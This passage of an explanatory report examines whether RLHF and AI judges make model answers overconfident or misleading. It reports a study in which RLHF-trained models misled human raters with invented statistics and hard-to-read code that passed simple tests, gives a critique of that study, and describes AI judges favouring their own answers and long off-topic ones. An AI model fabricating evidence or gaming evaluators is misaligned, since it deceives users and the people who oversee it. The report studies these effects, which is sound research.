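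Some overconfidence also arises before any training on ratings. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, through its stages of training. Errors made with high internal certainty rose from 0.28% of answers in the base model to 1.16% after fine-tuning on example answers, before preference training began. The answers were only about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain the rise. However, the study measured certainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and this can rise without the answers sounding more assertive.

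### Do raters become easier to mislead?

The effect matters most if training on ratings makes wrong answers harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

In the main task, Llama 2 7B read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model that had learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read.

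In the second task, another small model earned a reward for writing programs that passed their two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The table shows how people's judgments changed after RLHF.

| Training | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
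|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved more of the models' work although it had barely become more correct. On story questions with the task-specific reward, people judged the answers less accurately than if they had guessed. They used the full three minutes on story questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so they hadn't become less careful. When the researchers rewarded a model for actually being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

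Wen and colleagues examined how the wrong answers changed with training, but didn't measure assertiveness or length separately. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. The programs it wrote became harder to read, so people relied more on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

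Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training set-up produced much of this effect. The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. So in most cases the model couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't check it, and the main thing the model could learn was how to persuade.

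Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward, but gave the full stories to both the model being trained and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen slightly in their run of the original set-up. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the full stories is therefore the most likely reason for the improvement.

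They had the computing budget to rerun only this version, and they didn't repeat the human study. Their criticism applies less to the programming experiment, because passing two tests depends at least partly on whether a program works. But the code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged dense programs. With only ten raters, the rise in errors was barely statistically significant.

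In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that the missing story is realistic because people with limited time can't check a long source either, and the reward model was meant to stand in for them. This is a reasonable description of a hurried crowd rater. The experiment is therefore good evidence about training on judgments that hardly depend on the truth, but much weaker evidence about RLHF when the people or models giving the rewards can check the answers.

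### Replacing human raters with AI judges

Nobody appears to have trained two copies of the same chatbot, one on human ratings and one on an AI judge's ratings, and compared how assertive, long and accurate their answers became. The available studies compare only the ratings themselves.

In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 penalised serious errors more than the crowd did but also favoured longer answers more strongly. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three models from 2024 and 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge their rewritten pairs. The models disagreed with people most often over length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Training on these AI judges' ratings would probably have rewarded padding and flattery more than training on careful human ratings.

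When eight more recent models acted as judges, every one favoured its own answers, a different bias that could affect style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it.

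The judges ranked the same text, so the quality of the answer can't explain the gap. Ansari and colleagues didn't test whether length or tone caused it. But if a judge detects its own style and ranks it higher, a chatbot trained on those rankings could learn that style, including any tendency to write at length or leave out doubt. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several companies, which would reduce this risk only if the judges didn't all favour the same style.

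Ansari and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some AI judges gave long medical answers high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. In a similar test by Hosking and colleagues, crowd raters almost always gave the off-topic answer the lower score.
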